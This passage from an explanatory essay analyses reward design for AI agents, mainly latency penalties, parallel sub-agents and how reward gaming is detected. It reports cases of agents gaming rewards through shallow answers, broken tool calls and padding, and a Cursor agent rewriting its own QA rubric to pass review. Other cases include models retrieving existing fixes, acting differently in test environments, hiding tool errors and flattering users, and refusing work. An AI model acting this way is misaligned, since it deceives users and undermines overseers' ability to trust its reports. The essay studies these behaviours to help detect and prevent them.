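Here the process reward is the share of searches that found useful new information. If the final answer is wrong, the outcome reward is zero and the agent gets no reward for its searches. A similar rule would have removed the code-repair controller's incentive to collect bonuses without finishing. But it would also remove the reward Context-1 gets for finding relevant documents in failed runs, when an agent still learning to search may need that reward most.

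Context-1's reward uses a different method to limit the incentive to keep searching. It counts each relevant document only once towards trajectory recall, so the agent can't earn more by finding it again. The code-repair controller, by contrast, could keep earning bonuses by writing more tests.

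## Rewards for speed: shallow answers and pointless parallel work

Users also want agents to be fast. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the usual way of training agents doesn't reward low latency, so designers have to add a time penalty or impose a limit. An agent can then score better by working more efficiently or by skipping part of the work.

### SWE-check and the impatient user

Cognition's SWE-check is an agent that looks for bugs in code a programmer has just changed. When the programmer presses a shortcut key, the agent reads the change, looks up related code, and returns a list of bugs with suggested fixes. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that the existing models that were good enough for this job were too slow and expensive, so Cognition trained its own model with an outside partner.

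The training included a latency penalty based on how long Cognition's staff stayed with an early version before moving on. The penalty at any given time follows the share of users who would have left by then. *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), by Cognition's partner Applied Compute, gives the counts for 538 uses. The last column below rescales them so that the penalty runs from 0 to 1, as the two companies did. They also smoothed the curve, so their values will differ slightly.

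| Time since the user called SWE-check | Users who had moved on | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 25% | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 49% | 0.32 |
| 10 seconds | 60% | 0.46 |
| 30 seconds | 81% | 0.75 |
| 60 seconds | 88% | 0.85 |
| 120 seconds | 95% | 0.93 |

The first five seconds add 0.32 to the penalty, while the whole second minute adds less than 0.1. This makes sense if most of the people who mind waiting have left by then.

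The data measure patience only roughly. The published chart shows the time to the user's "next event", and some programmers may have kept typing while the agent worked. Starting the penalty at zero excludes people who did something else immediately, but not similar cases a few seconds later.

Feng and colleagues also estimated each training run's latency from the number of tokens the model wrote and the number of turns in which it called tools, instead of timing the run. Measured times would probably have reflected how busy the training servers were.

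Suppose each turn takes one second and the model writes 1,000 tokens a second. A run with six turns and 4,000 tokens has an estimated latency of ten seconds. If the agent makes the same lookups in two turns by sending several at once, the estimate falls to six seconds, and a real user would also wait less. But the estimate ignores how long each tool takes. A search counts as one turn whether it takes a tenth of a second or a minute, so an agent could appear faster by replacing several quick calls with one slow one. Neither company reports that SWE-check did this.

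### Scoring an empty list of bugs

The reward is a quality score plus the speed penalty. In training, the agent sees a change to public code whose bugs are already known. It lists the bugs it finds, and a program compares that list with the known bugs. The quality score again depends on precision P and recall R, this time for the reported bugs. If any item on the list combines two different problems, the whole list scores zero.

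These measures can be undefined when the list of known bugs or the list of reported bugs is empty, so Cognition set the values by hand. P and R are each 1 when both lists are empty and 0 when only one is, so an agent that reports no bugs gets full marks only if the change has no known bugs.

Early versions gave precision and recall equal importance, using the F-score with β = 1, and flagged many harmless changes as bugs. Cognition switched to β = 0.5, which favors precision. The F-score applies to averages over many tasks, but training needs a reward for each run. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the F-score with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting performance, which gave

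$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{1}{2}P + R$$

It looks odd that a score meant to favor precision gives recall twice the weight. The slopes of the F-score explain it. The weight on precision relative to recall is

$$\frac{\partial F_\beta/\partial P}{\partial F_\beta/\partial R} = \frac{R^2}{\beta^2P^2}$$

With β = 0.5, this equals ½ if the model's starting recall was about 35% of its precision. The model was missing so many bugs that better recall was the easiest way to raise the F-score. At the same starting point, β = 1 would have given precision a weight of only ⅛.

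Suppose the agent has found one definite bug and suspects a second. If precision has weight x and recall has weight 1, listing the second bug raises the expected reward when its chance of being real is above x/(1 + x). That threshold is 11% when x is ⅛ and 33% when x is ½, so the switch to β = 0.5 should discourage speculative additions.

It makes no difference when the agent has a single suspicion and the code is otherwise clean. Reporting the bug earns 1.5 if it is real, and staying silent earns 1.5 if it isn't, so the threshold for reporting is 50% whatever the weights.

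Some false alarms occurred simply because the model had no efficient tool for looking up a variable's definition. In one round of testing, staff complained that it kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by checking a definition. Cognition added such a tool to both the product and the training environment, then trained the model again.

### Quality first, speed second

Cognition first trained SWE-check on quality alone, which used most of the compute, and then added the latency penalty for a much shorter second phase. When it tried using the combined reward from the start, the model tended to become extremely fast but shallow, meeting the latency target while missing real bugs.

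To see why the order could matter, suppose a change contains one bug, finding it earns a reward of 1.5, and the latency penalty from the table applies at full strength. (Cognition hasn't published the strength it used.) The model can skim the change in 5 seconds or trace the code for 30.

| Strategy | Untrained model: chance of finding the bug | Average reward | Trained model: chance of finding the bug | Average reward |
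|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim for 5 seconds | 10% | −0.17 | 20% | −0.02 |
| Trace for 30 seconds | 30% | −0.30 | 60% | +0.15 |
| Trace efficiently for 10 seconds | not yet able | – | 55% | +0.37 |

An untrained model doesn't yet use extra time well, so it earns more reward by skimming than by tracing, and training makes tracing rarer. The model then gets little of the practice that would have made tracing worthwhile. A model that has already learned to trace does better if it keeps tracing and drops only the wasted work.

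Returning an empty list immediately makes the problem worse. It earns 0 on this buggy change, which is more than the untrained model earns with either strategy, and 1.5 on a clean one. If 40% of changes were clean, a model that always returned an empty list without looking at the code would average 0.6. The accounts of SWE-check don't specify whether the shallow model returned empty lists or poor ones.

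*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports the same effect of timing in a toy problem, where a model multiplies a list of numbers and can show more or less of its working. A length penalty produced an accurate and fast model when the researchers applied it after 50,000 steps of earlier training, but the model failed to learn the task when they applied it after 5,000.

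Putting quality first doesn't protect it indefinitely. During SWE-check's second phase, latency at first fell with almost no loss of performance, which then began to decline more noticeably. Cognition chose the tradeoff between speed and performance that suited its users.

Neither company has published figures for the combined-reward model or for the later decline. The finished model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out tasks from the same source as its training data. On bugs that Cognition collected from its own code, the model's F-score was 0.29 below that of Opus, compared with 0.49 below before training. Some of the remaining gap may have appeared in the second phase, because unfamiliar bugs may need the extra checking that a speed penalty removes.

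### Composer 2's curved penalty

Cursor's agent handles everything from one-line edits to tasks with hundreds of tool calls. Live training had cut Composer 1.5's latency by 10.3%, and for Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x measures effort. It is a weighted sum of the tokens the model spends on thinking, tool calls and its final message, the tokens the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The settings k and q determine how strongly the curve bends. The cost of a little more effort is the slope of the curve:

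$$C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

Cursor hasn't published its values for k and q. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty rises by 1 per unit of extra effort at the start, 0.5 per unit at x = 3 and 0.1 per unit at x = 99. If q = 0, it rises by 1 per unit throughout. Cursor uses a falling rate because it thinks users notice each bit of wasted effort more on an easy request than in the middle of a long job.

There is some evidence that a constant penalty is harmful. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty per reasoning step severely lowered a small model's performance on hard competition problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adjusts for difficulty more directly by measuring how often the model solves each problem and reducing the penalty on correct answers to problems it rarely solves. Cursor's formula reduces the penalty for further effort once the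 agent has already done a lot, without measuring difficulty.

If x gives more weight to a thinking token than to a token inside a tool call, an agent can lower its penalty by moving its reasoning into the code it writes. Cursor saw Composer leave long chains of thought in code comments during training, but it doesn't link them to the length penalty, and they could have had another cause. Cursor says it adds extra rewards to correct such habits when needed.

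One clear benefit was that Composer learned to make several tool calls at once. This lets the agent gather the same amount of information in fewer turns.

### When stopping still beats trying

Under a curved penalty, the total penalty for a long task can still be large. Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and each unit of C(x) subtracts 0.05. The penalty for a task that needs 99 units of effort is then 0.90. The table shows how likely success must be before finishing the task earns more than stopping. It also shows a straight-line penalty with the same total for comparison.

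| The agent's position | Curved penalty | Straight-line penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a 3-unit task | 10% | 3% |
| At the start of a 99-unit task | 90% | 90% |
| 80 units into the 99-unit task | 10% | 17% |

The curve gives an agent that is well into a long task more reason to finish it. It gives no extra reason to an agent that recognizes a long task at the outset, because the whole penalty still lies ahead. If failing or stopping scored −1 instead of 0, the 90% threshold would fall to 45%, because success would be worth two points more than stopping.

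The incentive is similar to that of a search agent that quits because every search carries a penalty. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, foresaw an extreme version while training an agent to write machine-learning scripts. They multiply each script's running time by an estimate of the reward that good scripts earn per second, and subtract the result from the script's reward. If that estimate is 0.01, a script that scores 0.8 after 100 seconds gets −0.2, while a script that crashes on its first line gets about 0 because it takes almost no time. They therefore treat every failed script as if it had run for the full time limit, and subtract another 10 points.

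Penalizing long wrong answers more than short ones is risky even when the penalty is tiny. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), models earned a bonus for short correct answers. Adding a length penalty on wrong answers, even one 30 times weaker than the bonus, led to very short reasoning and a sustained loss of accuracy. A model that can't solve a problem can still improve its score by giving a shorter wrong answer, and it may then also cut its reasoning short on problems it could have solved.

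Cursor doesn't mention exempting failed runs from its penalty, but it does leave out a common step in the training algorithm that would make the problem worse, dividing advantages by their standard deviation. It does so because the division hugely magnifies small differences in behavior when all attempts are equally correct. Suppose two attempts at a task both fail, with length penalties of 0.1 and 0.2. Their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. The division would turn these into +1 and −1, the same values it would give to a success and a failure.

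The cleanest comparison of remedies comes from a model that predicts what an online shopper will search for next. It isn't an agent, but the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) trained it from the same starting point with several rewards:

| Reward | Quality of predictions | Predictions with written reasoning | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5% | 92.0% | 52 tokens |
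| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
| Quality minus a length penalty | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Length penalty only on good predictions over a fixed length | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| Later design that scales the reward for brevity by quality | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

The simple length penalty seemed to work early in training, when quality was 72.8% and the median reasoning length was 6 tokens. With more training, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely, and quality fell below its starting level. Its predictions still read well, so someone skimming them could easily have missed the damage. They scored higher for expression than those of the model trained only on quality (0.81 against 0.76), but about half as high for fitting the shopper's behavior (0.39 against 0.76).

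Even when only correct answers are penalized for length, training can still discourage some of them. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer of at most median length, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all ten attempts at a problem are correct and half are long, the average reward is 0.75, so each long answer has an advantage of −0.25 and training discourages it even though it is correct. When correct answers are split evenly between short and long, this happens whenever the model gets more than two-thirds of its attempts right. The fix was to remove the negative signal for long correct answers while still reinforcing short ones.

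### SWE-1.6: less overthinking, similar results

A length penalty can also work as intended. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a new coding agent from Cognition that scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. But the agent overthought simple problems, reasoned in loops, checked its own work too often and made tool calls one at a time when it could have made them together.

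For the finished version, Cognition added a length penalty. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE 1.6*, report that the agent now loops far less and makes more parallel calls. They compared training with and without the penalty. With it, the number of turns stayed flat and the share of tasks solved remained similar.

This is good evidence that much of the preview's extra work was unnecessary. But Cognition published the comparison only as curves, and an average can hide a loss on the hardest tasks if the agent does better on easy ones. Separate results for tasks that the preview solved only after many turns would help show whether that happened.

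SWE-1.6 may also be an exception to the lesson from SWE-check. Cognition trained it from scratch for intelligence and user experience together, and reports no collapse into shallow work. The penalty may have been weaker, or Cognition may have introduced it partway through training. The tasks also differ. A coding agent that does too little usually leaves the bug unfixed, whereas a bug finder can get full marks on clean code by doing nothing. Training for quality first is a sensible precaution, but the two cases don't show that it is always necessary.

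An agent that finishes faster doesn't always save the user time. The preview learned to search with terminal commands instead of its own search tools, partly because this let it finish tasks faster. Users then had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, when they could otherwise have been doing something else. Counting tokens or turns wouldn't measure that lost time.

### Kimi K2.5's parallel sub-agents

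Dividing a task among several agents working at once can also save time. Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2, can act as an orchestrator that creates up to 100 sub-agents and gives each a part of the task. When training the model to do this, Kimi's developers updated only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed.

An orchestrator may never learn to delegate. At first it divides tasks badly, so doing everything itself earns more, and it stops trying to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls this "serial collapse". To prevent it, the developers added two temporary rewards to the one for solving the task:

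$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. This introduces the opposite problem, which the developers call "spurious parallelism". The orchestrator can earn the reward by creating many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. The second term, the finish reward, therefore depends on how many sub-agents complete their subtasks. If an orchestrator creates 12 sub-agents with impossible or confused instructions and three finish, it gets little from this term.

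The developers also changed how they count time. Their measure, critical steps, adds up the orchestrator's own steps and, for each group of sub-agents running in parallel, only the steps of the slowest one:

$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

Suppose the task is to research 12 companies, at five steps each. The orchestrator also needs one step to write the answer, and one to hand out the work if it delegates.

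| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone | 61 | 61 |
| Four sub-agents research three companies each | 62 | 17 |
| Twelve sub-agents research one company each | 62 | 7 |
| One sub-agent researches all 12 companies, and 11 others do trivial one-step tasks | 73 | 62 |

With a limit of 20 critical steps, only the second and third arrangements can finish the task. The fourth creates as many sub-agents as the third but saves no time.

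The two safeguards still leave a loophole. In the fourth arrangement, all 12 sub-agents complete their assignments, so the finish reward is at its maximum. Trivial sub-agents also add nothing to the critical steps as long as a slower one runs alongside them. An orchestrator could therefore divide the task properly and then add 20 pointless sub-agents to collect more of the parallelism reward.

The developers addressed this by gradually reducing the temporary rewards' λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that creating sub-agents was eventually no longer rewarded in itself. This removes the incentive to pad, but it doesn't penalize padding that the orchestrator has already learned, unless the extra sub-agents make the answer worse.

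*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this kind of training, describes the first term as a reward for being faster than a single agent working alone. If that were right, useless sub-agents would earn nothing from it, and the finish reward would have little to prevent. The developers describe the term as a reward for creating sub-agents, which fits the problem better. Zhang also notes that the developers haven't disclosed how quickly the temporary rewards faded, and found no principled method for setting such a schedule in the other work surveyed.

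On broad web searches, the trained system cut latency by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent and raised the F-score from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that much of the parallel work was useful. But there are no published results for versions without the finish reward or without the fading, and no figures for how often spurious parallelism occurred, so we can't tell which safeguard mattered most.

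*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a similar count, giving an orchestrator a bonus when its number of calls per round reaches a threshold. It adds this bonus to a separate reward for a correct answer, so the orchestrator can earn the bonus even when the answer is wrong.

### Duplicate searches in SWE-grep

An agent may do pointless parallel work even if it isn't rewarded for working in parallel. Cognition's code-search model, SWE-grep, can make up to eight tool calls at once. It searches for three rounds and answers in a fourth. In tests, Pan and colleagues found that increasing the number of parallel searches from four to eight cut the number of turns from six to four with no loss of performance.

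The reward measured only whether the model found the right files and lines, with precision weighted more heavily than recall. The full-size model still learned to make more calls, because they helped it find them. Small models also quickly reached the maximum number of calls, but partly by making duplicate calls, which returned no extra information.

Agents probably make pointless parallel calls because extra calls carry no penalty. If runs with many calls succeed more often on average, training reinforces making many calls, including useless ones. Making eight searches is also easier to learn than making eight that are all different and useful.

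To fix this, Cognition scaled each run's advantage by the average number of calls per turn, so that the model would first learn to use a small number of calls well. The post doesn't give the formula, but this aim suggests dividing the advantage by that average. A successful run with an advantage of +0.4 would then count as +0.2 if it averaged two calls per turn and +0.05 if it averaged eight.

Dividing would shrink negative advantages too, so training would discourage a failed run with eight calls less than a failed run with two. The model would learn more from runs with few calls, but the method wouldn't directly penalize duplicates. Ignoring repeated calls when counting, or returning an error for them, would address duplicates more directly. Pan and colleagues say the scaling helped stabilize training but don't report how many duplicates remained.

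### More parallelism, but not more time saved

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, such as downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a software failure and searching the web. Every orchestrator could call on the same selection of models as sub-agents and had to delegate the work. The benchmark uses two measures of parallel work:

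- The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running.
- The parallelism gain is the total time spent on all model and tool calls, divided by the time the task actually took.

Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but its gain was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate parallelism rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of sub-agents, because an orchestrator can lose time by waiting unnecessarily or repeating work.

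The result shows that the number of sub-agents running is a poor measure of time saved, which is a good reason not to use it as a lasting reward. It doesn't show that Kimi's training left it with a habit of spurious parallelism, because the test used different software from Kimi's own, and a sub-agent can raise the parallelism rate while it waits for something useful.

Parallelism gain would be a poor reward as well. Suppose three sub-agents each do 20 seconds of useful work at the same time. The calls total 60 seconds and the task takes 20, so the gain is 3. If the orchestrator adds three more sub-agents that repeat the same work, the calls total 120 seconds and the gain doubles to 6, but the user still waits 20 seconds.

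A safer comparison is how long a group of agents and a single agent each take to reach the same quality of answer, because duplicated work can't shorten that time. In Kimi's announcement of K2.5, a group of agents doing broad web searches needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same level of performance, and the reduction grew as the target rose.

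## How the gaming was noticed, and whether users catch it

An agent that games its reward usually earns more of it, so average reward rises during training, just as it does when the agent improves. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. To notice the gaming, a developer has to track the agent's actions as well as its reward, and count those actions separately for easy and hard tasks.

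### A rising reward with a hidden problem

In this invented example, two successive versions of an agent each receive 10,000 requests, 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard. A success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the training code drops any attempt with an invalid tool call, as Cursor's once did. On easy requests, the later version succeeds in 82% of scored attempts, up from 80%. On hard requests, it still succeeds in 20% of scored attempts, but it makes invalid tool calls three times as often.

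| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of scored attempts | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Invalid calls, all tasks | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Invalid calls, easy tasks | 2% | 1% |
| Invalid calls, hard tasks | 4% | 12% |
| Easy tasks solved | 78.4% | 81.2% |
| Hard tasks solved | 19.2% | 17.6% |

The average reward rises, and even the overall rate of invalid calls falls slightly. About a fifth of the rise in reward comes from the extra broken calls, which remove 80 attempts that would mostly have failed.

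Scoring every broken call as −1 would remove the incentive, but it wouldn't make the average more informative. With the same behavior, the earlier version would average 0.45 and the later one 0.50, because the gains on easy tasks outweigh the losses on hard ones. The average for hard tasks alone would fall from −0.62 to −0.65.

A small test suite could easily miss the change. With 50 hard tasks, a developer would expect two broken calls from the earlier version and six from the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. With 1,000 hard requests from real use, the developer would expect 40 and 120.

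### Which rates to watch

The same breakdown works for the other behaviors, although each rate can also change for innocent reasons.

| Rate | Pattern that suggests gaming | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | Rises on hard tasks, stays flat on easy ones | Hard tasks take more calls, so there are more chances for an error |
| Questions | Rises on requests that are clear but difficult | Users have started writing vaguer requests |
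| Edits | Falls on requests that ask for a change | More users want plans or explanations |
| Tool use | Falls on tasks where an older version needed the tool | The agent now finds the same facts with fewer calls |
| Early endings | Rises on tasks that an older version could finish | The agent works more efficiently |

The developer has to measure difficulty with something the agent can't influence. During Composer 2's training, Cursor picked harder problems partly by how many turns and thinking tokens they took. That is reasonable for choosing training problems but would work poorly for detecting gaming, because if the agent ended a hard task with a broken tool call on the second turn, the task would count as easy. A safer measure is how often an older, frozen version of the agent solved similar tasks.

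Cursor already has alerts that could catch some of this. Heule and Katz describe one that fires when a known type of error rises well above its usual level, which Cursor calculates separately for each tool and model. Once a week, an agent also searches the logs for new or recently spiking problems and files tickets about them. These alerts exist mainly to find bugs in the harness. Heule and Katz don't mention a breakdown by task difficulty, so a rise confined to hard tasks might not trigger an alert.

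An alert that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could also miss a slow rise. If the rate of broken calls grew by 2% of its previous value with each new checkpoint, it would triple after 56 checkpoints, which takes less than 12 days at one every five hours, but the alert would measure only a 2% rise each time. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed, older checkpoint would avoid this.

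Heule and Katz saw one model start to refuse work as its context window filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They named this "context anxiety" and reduced it by changing the prompt. They don't say what caused it, and it may have had nothing to do with reward. A developer who broke down refusals by task difficulty, but not by how full the window was, could mistake it for avoidance of hard tasks, because hard tasks also fill more of the window.

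### Composer 2's targeted tests

Rates from real use show that something has changed, but a developer can't choose what users ask for. Cursor therefore supplements its main benchmark with small test sets, each aimed at one aspect of Composer's behavior. Its staff choose situations likely to bring the behavior out and write a rubric for scoring the response. Three of the sets are particularly relevant here:

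- The intent test uses ambiguous prompts and assesses how the model deals with them.
- The eager-editing test asks questions that call for an answer and no change to the code.
- The interruption test measures how well the model copes when a user breaks in with feedback partway through a task.

The other two sets cover code quality and following instructions.

These tests have to be used together, because a model that has learned to avoid edits would do very well on the eager-editing test, where not editing is always right. If it always asked a question first, it might also do well on the intent test. It would do badly on clear but difficult requests, but none of the five test sets, as Cursor describes them, specifically covers those. The main benchmark, CursorBench, may partly fill this gap, since it consists of real programming tasks and a model that doesn't change the code should fail most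 of them. Cursor hasn't published scores for the targeted tests, so it is hard to say how sensitive they are.

A model may also behave differently when tested. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano said that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then try tricks that earned reward in the fake one. Cursor tries to keep the two alike by running its evaluations on a fixed copy of the production software.

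While monitoring training, Cursor noticed that Composer had begun to use the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor also penalizes the model for leaving items unfinished on its to-do lists. A score based on whether the code works could miss both problems.

### Reading transcripts and trying the product

Developers can only count behaviors they have already thought of, so to find others they have to look at what the agent did. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave the model tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase, and used the original tests to check the result. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Based on the tests alone, both would have counted as good solutions. Cursor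 found them with monitoring tools that are themselves agents.

In a later audit, Cursor had an agent read attempts at SWE-bench Pro, the set of software tasks mentioned earlier. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest effort setting, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

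Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of Opus's original score, but blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving a fix. How often a model takes a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how much the shortcut inflates its score, and developers need to measure both.

Cognition relied more on people. Its staff noticed SWE-1.6's overthinking when they used the preview in their own work, while the model's benchmark score was rising. Cognition also gave the preview to a small group of users to collect more feedback. Baronio and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like SWE-Bench Pro miss "Model UX", their term for qualities that include inferring what a user wants from incomplete information and letting the user see what the agent is doing.

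Staff trials are good for finding whatever annoys an experienced programmer. In SWE-check's case, staff found false alarms that they could recognize as false. They are less likely to notice a missed bug, because they usually don't know it's there either.

### Cursor's case for real users as judges

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. Real users are trying to get something done, so they are less forgiving than a simulation, where nothing outside the benchmark can expose a cheat. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. Each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

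A model also can't benefit from recognizing a fake environment if its environment is real. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer as tasks get longer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. If an agent skips the difficult half of a job, that should be harder to hide than one doubtful line.

But the argument depends mostly on the condition about the reward. If the reward really captured what users want, agents would have nothing to hack. Hacks appear where the reward fails to capture what users want, and in those cases users' displeasure helps only if it reaches the company by some route other than the reward.

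Neither of Cursor's two examples shows users catching the gaming. The rule that discarded broken tool calls also discarded the users' reactions, and Cursor says its own monitoring caught the needless questions. User complaints may have helped in either case, but Cursor's post mentions none.

Users sometimes file bug reports about cheating. In *Cursor Agent (Composer/Auto) "Reward Hacked" its own QA rubric to pass evaluation*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes an agent whose code had to satisfy a four-point checklist. The agent replaced the checklist with a ten-point version suited to its own code. The agents reviewing the work missed the change and approved the code, but the user noticed. This is one user's account, and it concerns a checklist in the user's project, not Composer's training reward.

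Finding problems this way also means that users lose time to a hack before anyone reports it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov pointed out that a failed simulated attempt wastes some computing time, while a failed live one gives a customer a bad experience.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known test of this argument comes from a chatbot. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

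OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

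Before the release, OpenAI ran a small A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model, and automated tests of its behavior generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

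This episode offers evidence for both sides. Wide use revealed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, which is roughly what Jackson and colleagues would predict. But the people in the A/B test were also real users, and their reactions helped get the update released. The test measured whether they liked the model, which favors a model that flatters them. OpenAI later said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

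### Users who are pleased to be misled

An earlier experiment points to a harder case, in which the affected users have no complaints. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They trained it in several rounds, each using conversations with the latest version.

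In one setting, the user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted the error. With training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never called the tool. This closely resembles Composer's broken calls, except that here the tool really had failed and the model gained by hiding the failure.

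In another setting, users brought personal problems to the model as they might to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them "gameable", meaning those users would reward the model for supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice.

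When 2% of users are gameable, an average would hide this almost completely. If a developer read 100 random conversations, two on average would involve a gameable user, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. The harmed users wouldn't report a bug, because they liked the answers. The model trained with this share of gameable users also scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

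This work is limited because language models played the users and the trained models were small even for 2024, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. The results show that training on ratings can produce targeted deception, but they don't show how often this happens in products. They do undermine the idea that every hack leaves a user dissatisfied.

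Dissatisfied users may not be able to say what is wrong, because finding the cause can require access to the software. In one case that didn't involve reward hacking, users of Claude Code complained for about two months in early 2026 that its work had become worse. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in the harness and none in the models. One was a bug in a change meant to reduce delays. The change should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

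### What users can see

How quickly users notice depends mostly on whether the gaming leaves something visibly undone.

| What the agent does | What the user sees at once | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a needless question | The question, and no edit | That the agent asks mostly when an edit is risky |
| Breaks a tool call and stops | An unfinished task | Whether the cause was an outage, a mistake or a learned habit |
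| Stops searching early | A quick, plausible answer | The document it never found |
| Skims code for bugs | A short or empty list | The bugs it missed |
| Conceals a tool error | A confirmation | The error |

The first two are irritating, so users have some reason to complain. But each user sees only a few sessions, and when the agent fails at a hard task, they will probably blame the task's difficulty. Only the company can see the pattern across thousands of sessions.

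The last three may actually please people. When Cognition let programmers compare models without knowing which was which, SWE-1.5 did better than the company had expected, and Cognition largely credits its speed. A fast, shallow answer could win approval in the same way. If that answer misses a bug that causes trouble three weeks later, the user may never connect the trouble with that session, and a reward based on reactions within the hour will already have been given.

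A company could look for these cases by giving the tasks from a small random sample of finished sessions to a slower, more thorough agent. If that agent regularly found bugs where the first had returned an empty list, and the gap widened with each checkpoint, the first agent would probably be learning to do less.

### Repairs aimed at the visible symptom

If a developer responds to a bad habit in the obvious way, by penalizing whatever made it noticeable, the incentive behind it can remain. Suppose Cursor had responded to Composer's falling editing rate by adding a small reward for any edit. The agent could then have collected the reward by adding a comment to the file before asking its needless question, and the editing rate would have recovered without the user's bug being fixed.

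Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to fix their booking assistant by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings, which users would eventually have discovered. But admitting the error still brought a bad rating, so it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognize, and it would be harder for a user too.

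*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that directly trained a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
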